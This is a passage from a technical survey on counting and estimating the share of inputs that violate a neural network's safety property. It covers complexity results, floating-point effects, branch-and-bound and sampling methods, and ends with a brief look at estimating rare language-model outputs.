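The study also provides some support for real-valued analysis. Verifiers that assume real arithmetic had found violating inputs for 208 of the problems, and in all but two cases these inputs still caused violations in the 32-bit C programs. This suggests that rounding seldom removes violations altogether, though it doesn't show that the number of violating inputs stays the same.

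For a network with a single input, a simpler way to get an exact count is to run the network on every float in the input range. Manino and colleagues trained 16 such networks to approximate a polynomial, and found the largest error of each by running it on every 32-bit float from −2 to 3, about 2.15 billion inputs. The same runs could have counted the violating inputs exactly. CBMC solved 45 of the 96 yes/no questions about these networks, and ESBMC solved 6. With two inputs over the same range, there would be about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations, too many to run.

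## How hard exact counting is in theory

The counters in the previous sections often ran out of time or memory on small networks. Better tools would help, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to believe that no tool can count exactly and quickly for every network.

### Counting compared with deciding

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an efficient algorithm can check. The standard example is whether a Boolean formula has a solution, where the solution itself is the proof. The class #P contains the problems of counting such proofs. A problem is hard for a class if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for the whole class, and complete if it also belongs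 to the class.

Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means that one does. It can be much harder. Suppose a neuron has four inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights 3, 5, 6 and 7, and turns on if the weighted sum is at least 10. It can turn on, since the weights add up to 21. But counting the inputs that turn it on means looking at the combinations of weights, and 9 of the 16 reach 10. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that this counting problem is #P-complete for a single neuron.

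They also show that counting becomes easy if the weights are small whole numbers. A program can then tabulate how many combinations produce each sum, which is why counting was easy for the single binarised neuron earlier. Counting is also easy for a binary decision diagram, such as those BDD4BNN produces, once the diagram has been built.

### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness results for networks rely on translating formulas into networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use a formula with four variables and three clauses:

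(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

Each clause rules out two of the 16 possible assignments, and no assignment breaks two clauses, so the formula has ten solutions. In slightly simplified form, the corresponding network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes

h1 = ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

h2 = ReLU(a + c − b − 1)

h3 = ReLU(b − c − d)

y = 3 − h1 − h2 − h3

Each hidden neuron is 1 if its clause fails and 0 if the clause holds. For example, h2 is 1 only if a and c are 1 and b is 0, the one combination for which the second clause fails. The output y is therefore 3 exactly when all three clauses hold. If the property requires y to stay below 3, the violating inputs are the ten solutions of the formula.

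The same translation works for any formula with three variables per clause and needs only one neuron per clause. A fast exact counter for networks would therefore give us a fast way to count the satisfying assignments of such formulas, and so to solve every problem in #P.

### Binarised networks and #DNN-Verification

Baluta and colleagues use a similar translation to prove that counting is #P-hard for binarised networks. Each clause gets a neuron that turns on if at least one part of the clause is true, and the output neuron turns on if all clause neurons are on.

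The construction in their preprint needs two small repairs. Its clause neurons turn on for every input, and a variable that appears in two clauses gets two unrelated inputs. Giving each variable a single input raises another problem, because binarised weights are never 0, so variables outside a clause also affect its neuron.

One solution is to supply each variable twice and restrict the region to inputs whose two copies are equal. A neuron gives both copies the same weight if the variable is in its clause and opposite weights if it isn't. An unused variable then contributes exactly one input that matches its weight, while a used one contributes two or none. In the example, each clause neuron has eight inputs and turns on if at least three match their weights. The region contains 16 inputs, and ten of them turn on the output neuron.

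Marzari and colleagues named the problem of counting a network's violating inputs #DNN-Verification and proved that it is #P-complete. Their proof uses clause neurons like those above, with inputs restricted to 0 and 1. Barceló and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that counting the inputs a ReLU network accepts is #P-complete under the same restriction.

The result requires the region to contain finitely many inputs, so Marzari and colleagues assume a discrete input space. Each input then has a short description, and running the network shows whether that input violates the property, which puts the problem in #P.

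On a grid finer than 0 and 1, however, the count may not match the number of solutions. If each input in the example can also be 1/2, 46 of the 81 inputs give y = 3. Setting every input to 1/2 satisfies all clauses of any such formula, even one that has no solution.

Katz and colleagues had encountered this difficulty in their earlier proof that ordinary verification is NP-hard. They added a test to each input that was meant to accept only values near 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange show that it accepts everything from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange instead require |x − 1/2|, which two ReLUs can compute, to equal 1/2 for every input. For x between 0 and 1, this holds only at 0 and 1. The number of violating inputs is then ten again, on any grid that includes 0 and 1 and even over the real numbers.

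Real-valued regions usually contain infinitely many violating inputs, so counting them is not a #P problem. Deciding whether a violating input exists is still in NP, because an activation pattern can serve as the short proof. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and an efficient algorithm can check whether any input with that pattern is a violation. But counting these proofs would count patterns instead of inputs, giving three for the running example.

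### Volume

The ten isolated points in the example have no volume, so this translation proves nothing about volume computation. It does if each point becomes a small cube. Let each input x take any real value from 0 to 1, and pass it through

t = ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2)

before the rest of the network, including the new test, uses it. The value of t is 0 for x up to 1/4 and 1 for x from 3/4. In between, it rises steadily, and the test rejects it.

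An input now violates the property only if every x lies in the lowest or highest quarter of its range and the resulting zeros and ones satisfy the formula. Each solution becomes a four-dimensional cube with side 1/4 and volume 1/256, so the violating region has volume 10/256, or about 3.9%. For a formula with n variables, multiplying the volume by 4ⁿ gives the number of solutions. Computing the exact volume of a network's violating region is therefore #P-hard.

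According to Chistikov and colleagues, Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of even a single polytope is #P-hard, including when the answer may contain a small error. Chistikov and colleagues also mention that the exact volume can be a fraction too long to write down efficiently.

Estimating the volume of one polytope to within a chosen factor is much easier than computing it exactly. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan's 1991 random-walk method does this in polynomial time for any convex body, with a probabilistic guarantee. But a network's violating region need not be convex. For 20 inputs and a formula with no clauses, the cube construction has 80 hidden neurons and a violating region of 2²⁰ separate cubes. A hit-and-run walk that starts in one cube never reaches another. Handling the cubes separately would take over a million estimates, or about 10³⁰ with 100 inputs.

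These cubes are all the same size, so their total volume is easy to calculate. Adding clauses to the formula removes some of the cubes, and no one knows an efficient way to count the rest.

The number of polytopes stays manageable if the network has few ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange point out that the yes/no question can be answered in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. The volume is then also easy to estimate by applying the random-walk method to each activation pattern.

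For larger networks, even computing the number of pieces on which the network is linear is difficult. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) that counting these pieces is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that even approximating the count is hard for networks with two or more.

### Relative and absolute error

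An estimate within a factor of 2 of the true count is 0 exactly when there are no violating inputs. It therefore answers the yes/no question, so computing it is NP-hard for networks. Loosening the tolerance to a factor of a million doesn't help, for the same reason. The cube construction shows that the same is true for volume.

Randomness probably doesn't help either. Baluta and colleagues note that an efficient randomised method with this kind of guarantee would imply NP = RP. Fast randomised algorithms could then solve every problem in NP, with only a small risk of missing a solution that exists. Few researchers expect this to be true.

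The table compares the difficulty of three tasks for four kinds of set. "Easy" means that an efficient algorithm exists. In the last column, that algorithm may be randomised.

| Set to measure | Is it empty? | Exact size | Size within a chosen factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 inputs that turn on one neuron | easy | #P-complete | easy |
| Volume of one polytope | easy | #P-hard | easy |
| Inputs accepted by a decision diagram | easy | easy | easy |
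| 0/1 inputs that violate a property of a ReLU network | NP-complete | #P-complete | NP-hard |

Barceló and colleagues also showed that the count for one neuron can be estimated efficiently. A set can therefore be hard to count exactly and still easy to estimate, but only if it is easy to check whether the set is empty.

Allowing a fixed absolute error makes the problem much easier. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate R to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network or the region. For an error of 0.001, the bound gives about 1.85 million inputs, which a computer can run through a small network in seconds.

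This is often good enough for comparing networks, but not for finding rare violations. One of VerQ2's regions had 374 violating inputs among nearly three billion, and an estimate of 0 would be well within the permitted error. According to Chistikov and colleagues, sampling takes on the order of 1/p samples to estimate a small share p to within a constant factor. For a formula with 100 variables and one solution, that is about 10³⁰ samples.

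Chistikov and colleagues nevertheless describe volume estimation with an absolute error as #P-complete. They presumably mean errors that can be exponentially small. For a formula with 50 variables, knowing the share of solutions to within less than 1/2⁵¹ would be enough to determine the exact count, but reaching that accuracy by sampling would take about 10³¹ inputs.

### Passing the hard part to a solver

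Hashing methods such as ApproxMC can handle rare solutions because they use a solver to search for them instead of relying on random inputs to hit one. Chistikov and colleagues cite a general result by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani that a randomised algorithm can approximate any problem in #P to within a chosen factor in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. The theory counts each call as a single step, however long a real solver would take.

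Estimating a count is therefore not much harder than deciding whether it is zero. Exact counting seems considerably harder. Barceló and colleagues say researchers widely believe that #P is harder than the class of problems an NP algorithm can solve with access to an NP solver.

The user can make the factor as small as they want by combining several copies of the formula into one. Suppose a method is accurate to within a factor of 2 and the true count is 10, so the estimate can be anywhere from 5 to 20. Three copies combined, each with its own variables, have 10³ = 1,000 solutions, and the method returns between 500 and 2,000. Taking the cube root narrows the range to between 7.9 and 12.6. More copies narrow it further, but each one makes the formula longer and harder to solve.

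Chistikov and colleagues regard hashing and sampling as complementary, because hashing performs better when the share of solutions is close to zero and sampling when it is not too small.

### What finite precision changes

Rounding and overflow could in principle put verification into a harder class. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, examine this for the yes/no question. They distinguish two ways of stating the property. A linear specification is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A bit-vector specification can refer to individual bits, so it can also describe sets with gaps, such as "x is 0 or 1". Their results are:

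| Network and number format | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Format given separately: fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Format given separately: floating-point, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Format given separately: any floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

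PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proofs can be exponentially long. Both include NP.

If the weights are already stored in the format, a violating input is a short proof that can be checked by running the network with all its rounding. The proof is no longer guaranteed to be short if the format is a separate part of the problem. The instruction "use 1,000,000 bits per number" gives the precision in seven digits, but a single input value then takes up a million bits. General floating-point formats add another difficulty because adding two numbers can require a very long shift, and an algorithm that reads the numbers bit by bit has to store everything in between.

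Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness result in 2021. Alsmann and colleagues complain that people wrongly attribute it to quantisation, when the richer specification language is responsible. Their own table shows that the specification language is only part of the explanation, since bit-vector specifications make no difference as long as the weights are stored in the format. The harder cases therefore don't apply to a network stored in an ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit format.

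The proof for linear specifications with a separate format seems to have a gap. It relies on exact linear programs having solutions with few digits, but rounding can create violations that don't exist in exact arithmetic. In the earlier example where all violations had x1 = 3/4, each violating x2 has at least 24 binary digits after the point, one more than the 23 fraction bits of a 32-bit float. With a million fraction bits, the corresponding inputs would need over a million digits, far more than the proof allows. The theorem may still be true, but would need a different proof.

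Alsmann and colleagues don't consider counting, but their reasoning implies that counting the violating inputs is in #P for both fixed-point and floating-point networks if the weights are stored in the format, because each input is short and easy to check. In this classification, a bit-exact floating-point count is no harder than counting the solutions of a Boolean formula.

It is also no easier. A bit-vector specification can restrict each input to 0 or 1, so the formula network computes only with small whole numbers, which any format with enough range represents exactly. A linear specification can't impose this restriction, so it needs the test based on |x − 1/2|. The test is exact in fixed-point arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic it also accepts any x so small that 1/2 − x rounds to 1/2. That includes about 850 million 32-bit numbers, so the network would have far more violating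 inputs than the formula has solutions.

The yes/no proof still works, because these tiny numbers behave like 0. It also preserves the count if the inputs range from 1 to 2 instead, with 1 for false and 2 for true. Floats are evenly spaced in this range, so x − 3/2 is always exact, and giving each input its own output avoids the rounding that could occur in a sum. Counting is therefore #P-complete for stored floating-point networks with either type of specification.

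These arguments don't extend to problems that specify the format separately. Two inputs of a million bits each allow counts with about 600,000 decimal digits, but the length of an answer to a #P problem must be polynomial in the size of the problem. Counting in this setting is therefore outside #P, even if the yes/no question is NP-complete, and the results for the yes/no question don't determine how hard counting is.

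### Worst cases and trained networks

All of these results concern the hardest networks of a given size, but Sälzer and Lange show that such networks can be very simple. The yes/no question remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For deeper networks, it remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Sälzer and Lange conclude that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness.

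A simple architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is easy to verify. But the networks in the proofs encode difficult logical formulas, and there is no evidence that training on images or medical data produces similar networks. NPAQ solved 97.1% of its formulas within a day, even though its counting problem is #P-hard to solve exactly and NP-hard to approximate.

Problems that are easy in theory can also be slow to solve in practice. For networks with two real-valued inputs and a fixed number of layers, the number of linear pieces grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Yet the exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues, which works on a grid, took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons.

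Problems in the same complexity class can also differ in running time. Verification is NP-complete both for exact arithmetic and for stored floating-point networks, and Alsmann and colleagues infer that sound tools for finite precision can be built without asymptotic overhead. But in the benchmark of C programs described earlier, verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic gave correct answers to fewer than 10% of the questions about complete networks on average.

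## Giving up exactness to reach larger networks

Most of the exact methods so far stopped at a few hundred neurons or a handful of free inputs. Methods that handle larger problems return a range or an estimate instead of a count. Some ranges are certain to contain the true violation rate, while others have a small, known probability of missing it. Running the network on random inputs scales best.

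### Proving parts of the region

A verifier that can't decide anything about a whole region may still be able to prove that a small box inside it is entirely safe or entirely violating. Branch and bound uses this to narrow down the violation rate. It starts with the whole region as one undecided box, and each round has four steps:

1. Pick the undecided box with the largest volume or probability.
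2. Cut it into smaller boxes.
3. Use a fast verifier to calculate limits on the network's output in each new box.
4. Mark each new box as safe, violating or undecided.

The violating boxes give a sound lower bound on the violation rate, and adding the undecided ones gives an upper bound.

In the running example, suppose the first round cuts the unit square at x1 = 1/2 and x1 = 3/4. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, the output y is at least (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 − 1. This exceeds 1/2 when x1 is above 3/4, so the property fails everywhere in the right-hand strip.

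In the left half, both neurons' sums lie between −1 and 1/2. Over this range, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/3, so y is at most (2x1 + 1)/3, which can be as high as 2/3. The true maximum is 1/2, but this verifier can't prove that, so the left half stays undecided along with the middle strip. The verifier can therefore show only that the violation rate is between 25% and 100%.

The second round picks the largest undecided box, the left half, and cuts it at x2 = 1/2. In each of the two new boxes, one neuron is always off and the other is at most 1/2, so both boxes are safe. The range shrinks to between 25% and 50%, and the true rate is 31.25%.

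In the middle strip, the boundary between safe and violating inputs runs diagonally, so some boxes will always straddle it. Halving the side of these boxes halves their total area but doubles their number. With d inputs, halving the gap between the two bounds multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2ᵈ⁻¹. This factor is 16 for five inputs, 256 for nine, and a 236-digit number for a 784-pixel image.

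### Choosing better cuts

Boetius, Leue and Sutter applied branch and bound to probabilistic verification in 2024. In its basic form, the method cuts each box in half along its longest side. Li and colleagues try to place the cuts near the boundary instead. They draw random inputs from the box, discard most of those whose outputs are far from the boundary, and fit a regression tree to the rest. The tree is a series of cuts that separates inputs with different outputs. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, they used a tree of depth five, which produces at most 32 new boxes per round.

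The verifier CROWN then checks each box. Since the random inputs only determine where to cut, a poor sample slows the computation but can't make the bounds wrong.

Li and colleagues compared the two ways of cutting on nine networks trained to imitate ACAS Xu networks, with tanh activations instead of ReLUs. Both methods ran on a graphics processor with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Here are three of the results:

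| Network | Probability of safety, Li and colleagues | Time | Probability of safety, basic method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1 | 0.987 to 1.000 | 68 s | 0.985 to 1.000 | 1,413 s |
| 1-6 | 0.982 to 1.000 | 264 s | 0.940 to 1.000 | 1,800 s |
| 3-7 | 0.867 to 0.945 | 1,339 s | 0.768 to 1.000 | 1,800 s |

The basic method reached the time limit on seven of the nine networks. Its upper bound on the safe rate was 1.0000 every time, so it proved almost no boxes to be violating. For network 3-7, it could not rule out that the network is always safe, although the other method shows a violation rate of at least 5.5%.

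On the original ACAS Xu networks, Li and colleagues' ranges were 0.015 to 0.076 wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute in parallel. Because the cut-off was 0.00001 per box, a width of 0.076 means that more than 7,600 boxes were left undecided.

The method did worse on the nine-input rocket-landing controllers. For one controller and property, the range was 0.65 wide, so it gives very little information about the network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of inputs is still the main limit in the worst case. They suggest replacing boxes with more flexible shapes.

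### Splitting on neurons

Wang and Tsiotras's method, BaB-prob, splits the problem by neuron instead of cutting up the input space directly. It picks a neuron that could be on or off and considers the two cases separately. In each case it calculates linear bounds on the output and on the neurons' sums, then uses them to bound the probability of a safe output.

The same procedure can bound the violation rate in the running example. Before any split, linear bounds put the rate between 25% and 100%. Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases:

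- If the neuron is off, inputs that violate the property make up between 6.25% and 25% of the square.
- If it is on, they make up between 21.9% and 41.7%.

The total is therefore between 28.1% and 66.7%. Splitting on the second neuron in both cases makes the network linear on each resulting region, and both bounds then equal 31.25%.

Splitting on every neuron is the same as listing all activation patterns, which gives the exact answer but can take exponentially long. The method is useful if the range becomes narrow enough before every neuron has been split. In the experiments, it only had to decide whether the probability of a safe output was at least 95%, so it could stop as soon as the range lay entirely on one side of that threshold.

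The table compares BaB-prob with the method by Boetius and colleagues, which splits on inputs. It shows the share of problems each method settled within 120 seconds and the average time, which seems to count each failure as 120 seconds. BaB-prob has two variants that choose neurons differently, and the table gives results for the better one.

| Networks | Inputs | Splitting on inputs | BaB-prob |
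|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92%, 15 s | 48%, 64 s |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 42%, 74 s | 99.8%, 1 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19%, 98 s | 100%, 2 s |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7%, 112 s | 57%, 57 s |

Splitting on inputs works better with five inputs, and splitting on neurons works better with 30 or more. BaB-prob settles fewer problems as the network gets deeper. On digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, it settled all 30 problems for networks with two hidden layers, 93% for those with six and 57% for those with ten. PROVEN, an older method that calculates linear bounds once and never splits, took 0.05 seconds on the ten-layer network but settled 7% of the problems.

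Li and colleagues required the basic method to continue until every undecided box was tiny, and they report that it did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks they tested. This seems to contradict the 92% for ACAS Xu, but a range of 0.96 to 1 would have been enough to answer Wang and Tsiotras's question.

### How sound BaB-prob is in practice

Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound if its probabilities are exact. Each case describes a polytope, and calculating the exact probability of a polytope with hundreds of dimensions takes a long time. The program therefore estimates each probability from 100,000 random samples, so its results have a probabilistic guarantee.

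Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems their program settled. The true confidence may be lower, because their calculation treats the set of cases as fixed, whereas the program keeps splitting cases until the estimates give an answer.

Using random samples also weakens the case for splitting. Running the network itself on 100,000 random inputs would estimate the probability of a safe output to within 0.7 percentage points, with 99.99% confidence. That would be enough to tell whether the probability meets the 95% threshold, unless the estimate fell between 94.3% and 95.7%. BaB-prob uses this many samples for every bound it calculates. Its advantage would be much clearer if it calculated the probabilities exactly, or if the threshold were extremely close to 100%.

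The noise in the image tests was also very small. For handwritten digits, 99.7% of noisy images were within a distance of 0.02 of the original. If this is Euclidean distance and brightness runs from 0 to 1, a typical pixel changed by about 0.0007, less than a fifth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image.

### Following one branch at random

The remaining methods accept a small probability of error from the start. CountingProVe, by Marzari and colleagues, builds on an exact algorithm that uses a verifier to check whether a box contains any inputs that violate the property and whether it contains any that satisfy it. If either check finds none, the box is finished. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half.

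On a grid with two decimal places, the algorithm finds 8,951 violating inputs among the 10,201 possible inputs to the miniature network from the beginning of the report, a violation rate of 87.7%. But it has to finish every branch, and each box can require two calls to the verifier.

CountingProVe finishes only one randomly chosen branch per run:

1. Try to count the violating inputs in the current box exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
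2. If this fails, draw random violating inputs and cut the box at their median along one input, so that each side contains about half of the violations.
3. Flip a coin to choose one side, discard the other and return to step 1.
4. Once an exact count succeeds after s cuts, multiply it by 2ˢ and divide by a small safety factor, 2ᵝ.

CountingProVe's cuts resemble ApproxMC's parity constraints, which also halve the number of solutions until few enough remain to count. Cuts along one input split the violations less evenly, but this is acceptable because CountingProVe only needs a lower bound.

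In the running example, an ideal first cut would be at x1 = 0.84, with half of the violating area on each side. Suppose the sample puts the median at 0.8 instead. The left side then contains a violating area of 0.1125 and the right side 0.2, so doubling the area on the side that is kept gives either 22.5% or 40%. These average to 31.25%, the true rate. The average is correct wherever the cut is, because each violating input has a 50% chance of being kept and counts double if it is.

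With the safety factor, the average result is the true rate divided by 2ᵝ. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative exceeds 2ᵝ times its average with a probability of at most 1/2ᵝ, so this is also the most likely a single run is to overestimate the true rate. CountingProVe repeats the process t times and reports the smallest result. That result is too high only if every run was too high, which has a probability of at most 1/2ᵝᵗ.

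Marzari and colleagues chose β = 0.02 and t = 350 runs. The estimate from a single run then has up to a 98.6% chance of being too high, but the chance that all 350 are too high is at most 1/2⁷, or 0.8%. A bad sample makes the lower bound less useful but doesn't affect this guarantee.

Running the same algorithm on the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues give a confidence of at least 99% for the resulting range, but their argument guarantees only about 98.4%, because either end could be wrong.

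| Network | Inputs | CountingProVe's range | Time | Exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hidden neurons | 2 | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min | 20.78%, 234 min |
| 64 hidden neurons | 5 | 48.6% to 52.2% | 124 min | none in 24 hours |
| 64 hidden neurons | 10 | 74.3% to 77.2% | 300 min | none in 24 hours |
| ACAS Xu 2-7 | 5 | 2.4% to 5.2% | 240 min | none in 24 hours |

CountingProVe is clearly better than the exact algorithm, but plain sampling would be better still for these problems. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 random inputs are enough to give a 99% confidence interval as narrow as any range in the published results. Running networks of this size on that many inputs takes well under a second.

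### Faster versions and rare violations

*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) made both approaches faster. Its program, ProVe_SLR, checks many boxes at once on a graphics processor. It also uses linear bounds like those in the running example, so it needs fewer cuts.

ProVe_SLR found a violation rate of 1.43% for one ACAS Xu network in 8 hours and 46 minutes, and 0.15% for another in 12 hours and 21 minutes. A version of CountingProVe based on ProVe_SLR gave a lower bound of 1.28% for the first network in 45 minutes and 0.10% for the second in 59 minutes. The original CountingProVe took over two hours for each.

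ProVe_SLR also handled robot-navigation networks with 9 and 13 inputs, taking between three and six hours. But in the published example with 9 inputs, seven of the inputs could vary by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difficulty depends on both the number of inputs and how much the output varies within the region, so these results don't show that the program can handle 9 or 13 inputs that vary freely.

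The rates from ProVe_SLR are called exact, but boxes can't match a slanted boundary perfectly. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) explain that the original ProVe keeps splitting each box until it can classify it as safe or unsafe, or until it reaches a chosen precision. They describe its result as an over-approximation of the unsafe region. If ProVe_SLR stops in the same way, its rates are exact only up to that precision.

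Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli argue that such programs are necessary because sampling can miss rare violations. They tested a network with three inputs on a million random inputs and found no violation, whereas ProVe_SLR found a violation rate of 0.00012%. This example is less convincing than it looks, because at that rate a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average and have a 30% chance of containing none. Four million samples would have a 99% chance of containing at least one, and a network this small can process them in seconds.

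The later paper *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari and others, 2024) replaces the verifier with sampling. Its method still cuts the region into boxes, but it accepts a box as safe if all random inputs drawn from it are safe. If 4,603 independent inputs are all safe, one can conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99.9% of the box is safe. According to Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, this method is orders of magnitude faster than their own and only slightly less precise.

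Unlike a single violation rate, the result shows where the network is mostly safe. But an accepted box may still contain violations, and when there are thousands of boxes, each one needs a higher confidence for the whole map of boxes to be reliable.

### Provero and the cost of precision

Provero, a 2021 tool by Baluta, Chua and colleagues, samples the region instead of dividing it. The user chooses a threshold, a margin and a permitted probability of error. Provero then runs the network on random inputs until it can report whether the violation rate is below the threshold or above the threshold plus the margin. If the true rate lies between the two, either answer is acceptable.

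The number of samples depends on the distance g between the two rates that the test has to distinguish. With an error probability of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality gives 9.2/g²:

| Rates to distinguish | g | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0.1 | 921 |
| 10% and 11% | 0.01 | 92,103 |
| 10% and 10.1% | 0.001 | 9.2 million |

Provero saves samples by starting with a large distance and reducing it only if the result is unclear. If the threshold is 10% and the true rate is 1%, the first few tests will usually settle the question, but a true rate of 9.99% requires a test at nearly full precision.

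The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, as with the sampling estimates in the previous section. A larger network only takes longer to run on each sample, whereas the number of cases in the splitting methods can grow exponentially.

### Samples needed for a rare violation

Sampling becomes expensive for regions like the one in which VerQ2 found 374 violating inputs among 2,951,578,112. If p is the violation rate, the chance that n random inputs all miss the violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to be at most 1%, n must be at least

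ln(100)/p ≈ 4.605 × 7,891,920 ≈ 36.3 million.

A small network can process 36 million inputs in minutes, but this only gives a 99% chance of finding at least one violation. Estimating the number of violations to within 10%, with 95% confidence, requires finding about 384 of them. Finding that many would take around three billion random inputs, slightly more than the region contains, so checking every input once would be easier.

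Random sampling can't prove that a region contains no violations. If 36.3 million random inputs include none, one can conclude with 99% confidence only that the region has fewer than about 374.

Corsi and colleagues trained thousands of networks with reinforcement learning and found that violating inputs can be concentrated in small parts of the input space, where ordinary testing is unlikely to find them. They also found that a few such inputs can greatly affect the system's safety.

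### Sampling and floating-point arithmetic

The main advantage of sampling is that it runs the deployed program. Each result includes every rounding step, so there is no need to encode floating-point arithmetic or prove a limit on the rounding error. This works for any number format, including the 16-bit formats for which Murray's tool could certify nothing.

The test has to use the same software and hardware as the deployed network, because adding numbers in a different order can change the result. It also has to draw inputs from an appropriate distribution. Testing real points picked uniformly at random and rounded to the nearest float estimates the weighted share described earlier, while random bit patterns would mostly be numbers close to zero.

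The splitting methods in this section mostly prove their bounds for real arithmetic. A sound bound from Li and colleagues therefore holds for the mathematical network, but not necessarily for the floating-point program that people run. A sampling estimate is uncertain, but it applies to that program.

### Combining proof and sampling

In 2023, Downing and Bultan proposed using sampling for regions with many violations and symbolic analysis for regions with few or none. They point out that such combinations already work well for testing ordinary software.

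Li and colleagues use random inputs to decide where to cut, and CountingProVe uses them to balance its cuts. One could also prove as much of the region as possible and then sample only the undecided part. For ACAS Xu network 1-6, Li and colleagues left 1.53% of the probability undecided. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of safety to within 0.1 percentage points with 99% confidence would take about 620 random inputs from the undecided boxes, compared with about 2.6 million from the whole distribution without the proofs.

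The proofs and samples would still be based on different arithmetic, so the combined result would need an allowance for rounding. For a network this small, drawing 2.6 million samples is also much faster than constructing the proofs. Combining the two would be most useful for getting a very precise estimate or if each run of the network were slow.

The table summarises the main approaches. It gives the largest network size with reported results for each method, though the method may not have solved every problem of that size.

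| Approach | Guarantee | Arithmetic | Largest network reported | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on inputs (Li and colleagues) | sound bounds | real | 300 neurons with 5 inputs; 100 neurons with 9 inputs | number of inputs |
| Splitting on neurons (Wang and Tsiotras) | sound in theory, probabilistic in practice | real | 10 layers of 1,024 neurons, 3,072 inputs | number of neurons that can be on or off |
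| CountingProVe (Marzari and colleagues) | probabilistic bounds | real | 300 neurons with 5 inputs | hundreds of repeated exact counts |
| Sampling (Provero) | probabilistic | whatever the program uses | "very large networks", according to Downing and Bultan | rare violations |

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have also tried to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tested two approaches on small language models, using outputs too rare for ordinary sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the output more likely and corrects for having favoured them. The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare output. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. *Forecasting Rare Language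 Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small set of queries to the much larger number a model receives after release. However, importance sampling can miss an entire group of inputs, and extrapolation fails if rare cases don't follow the pattern of common ones. Neither study provides a sound bound or a probabilistic guarantee that covers these errors.
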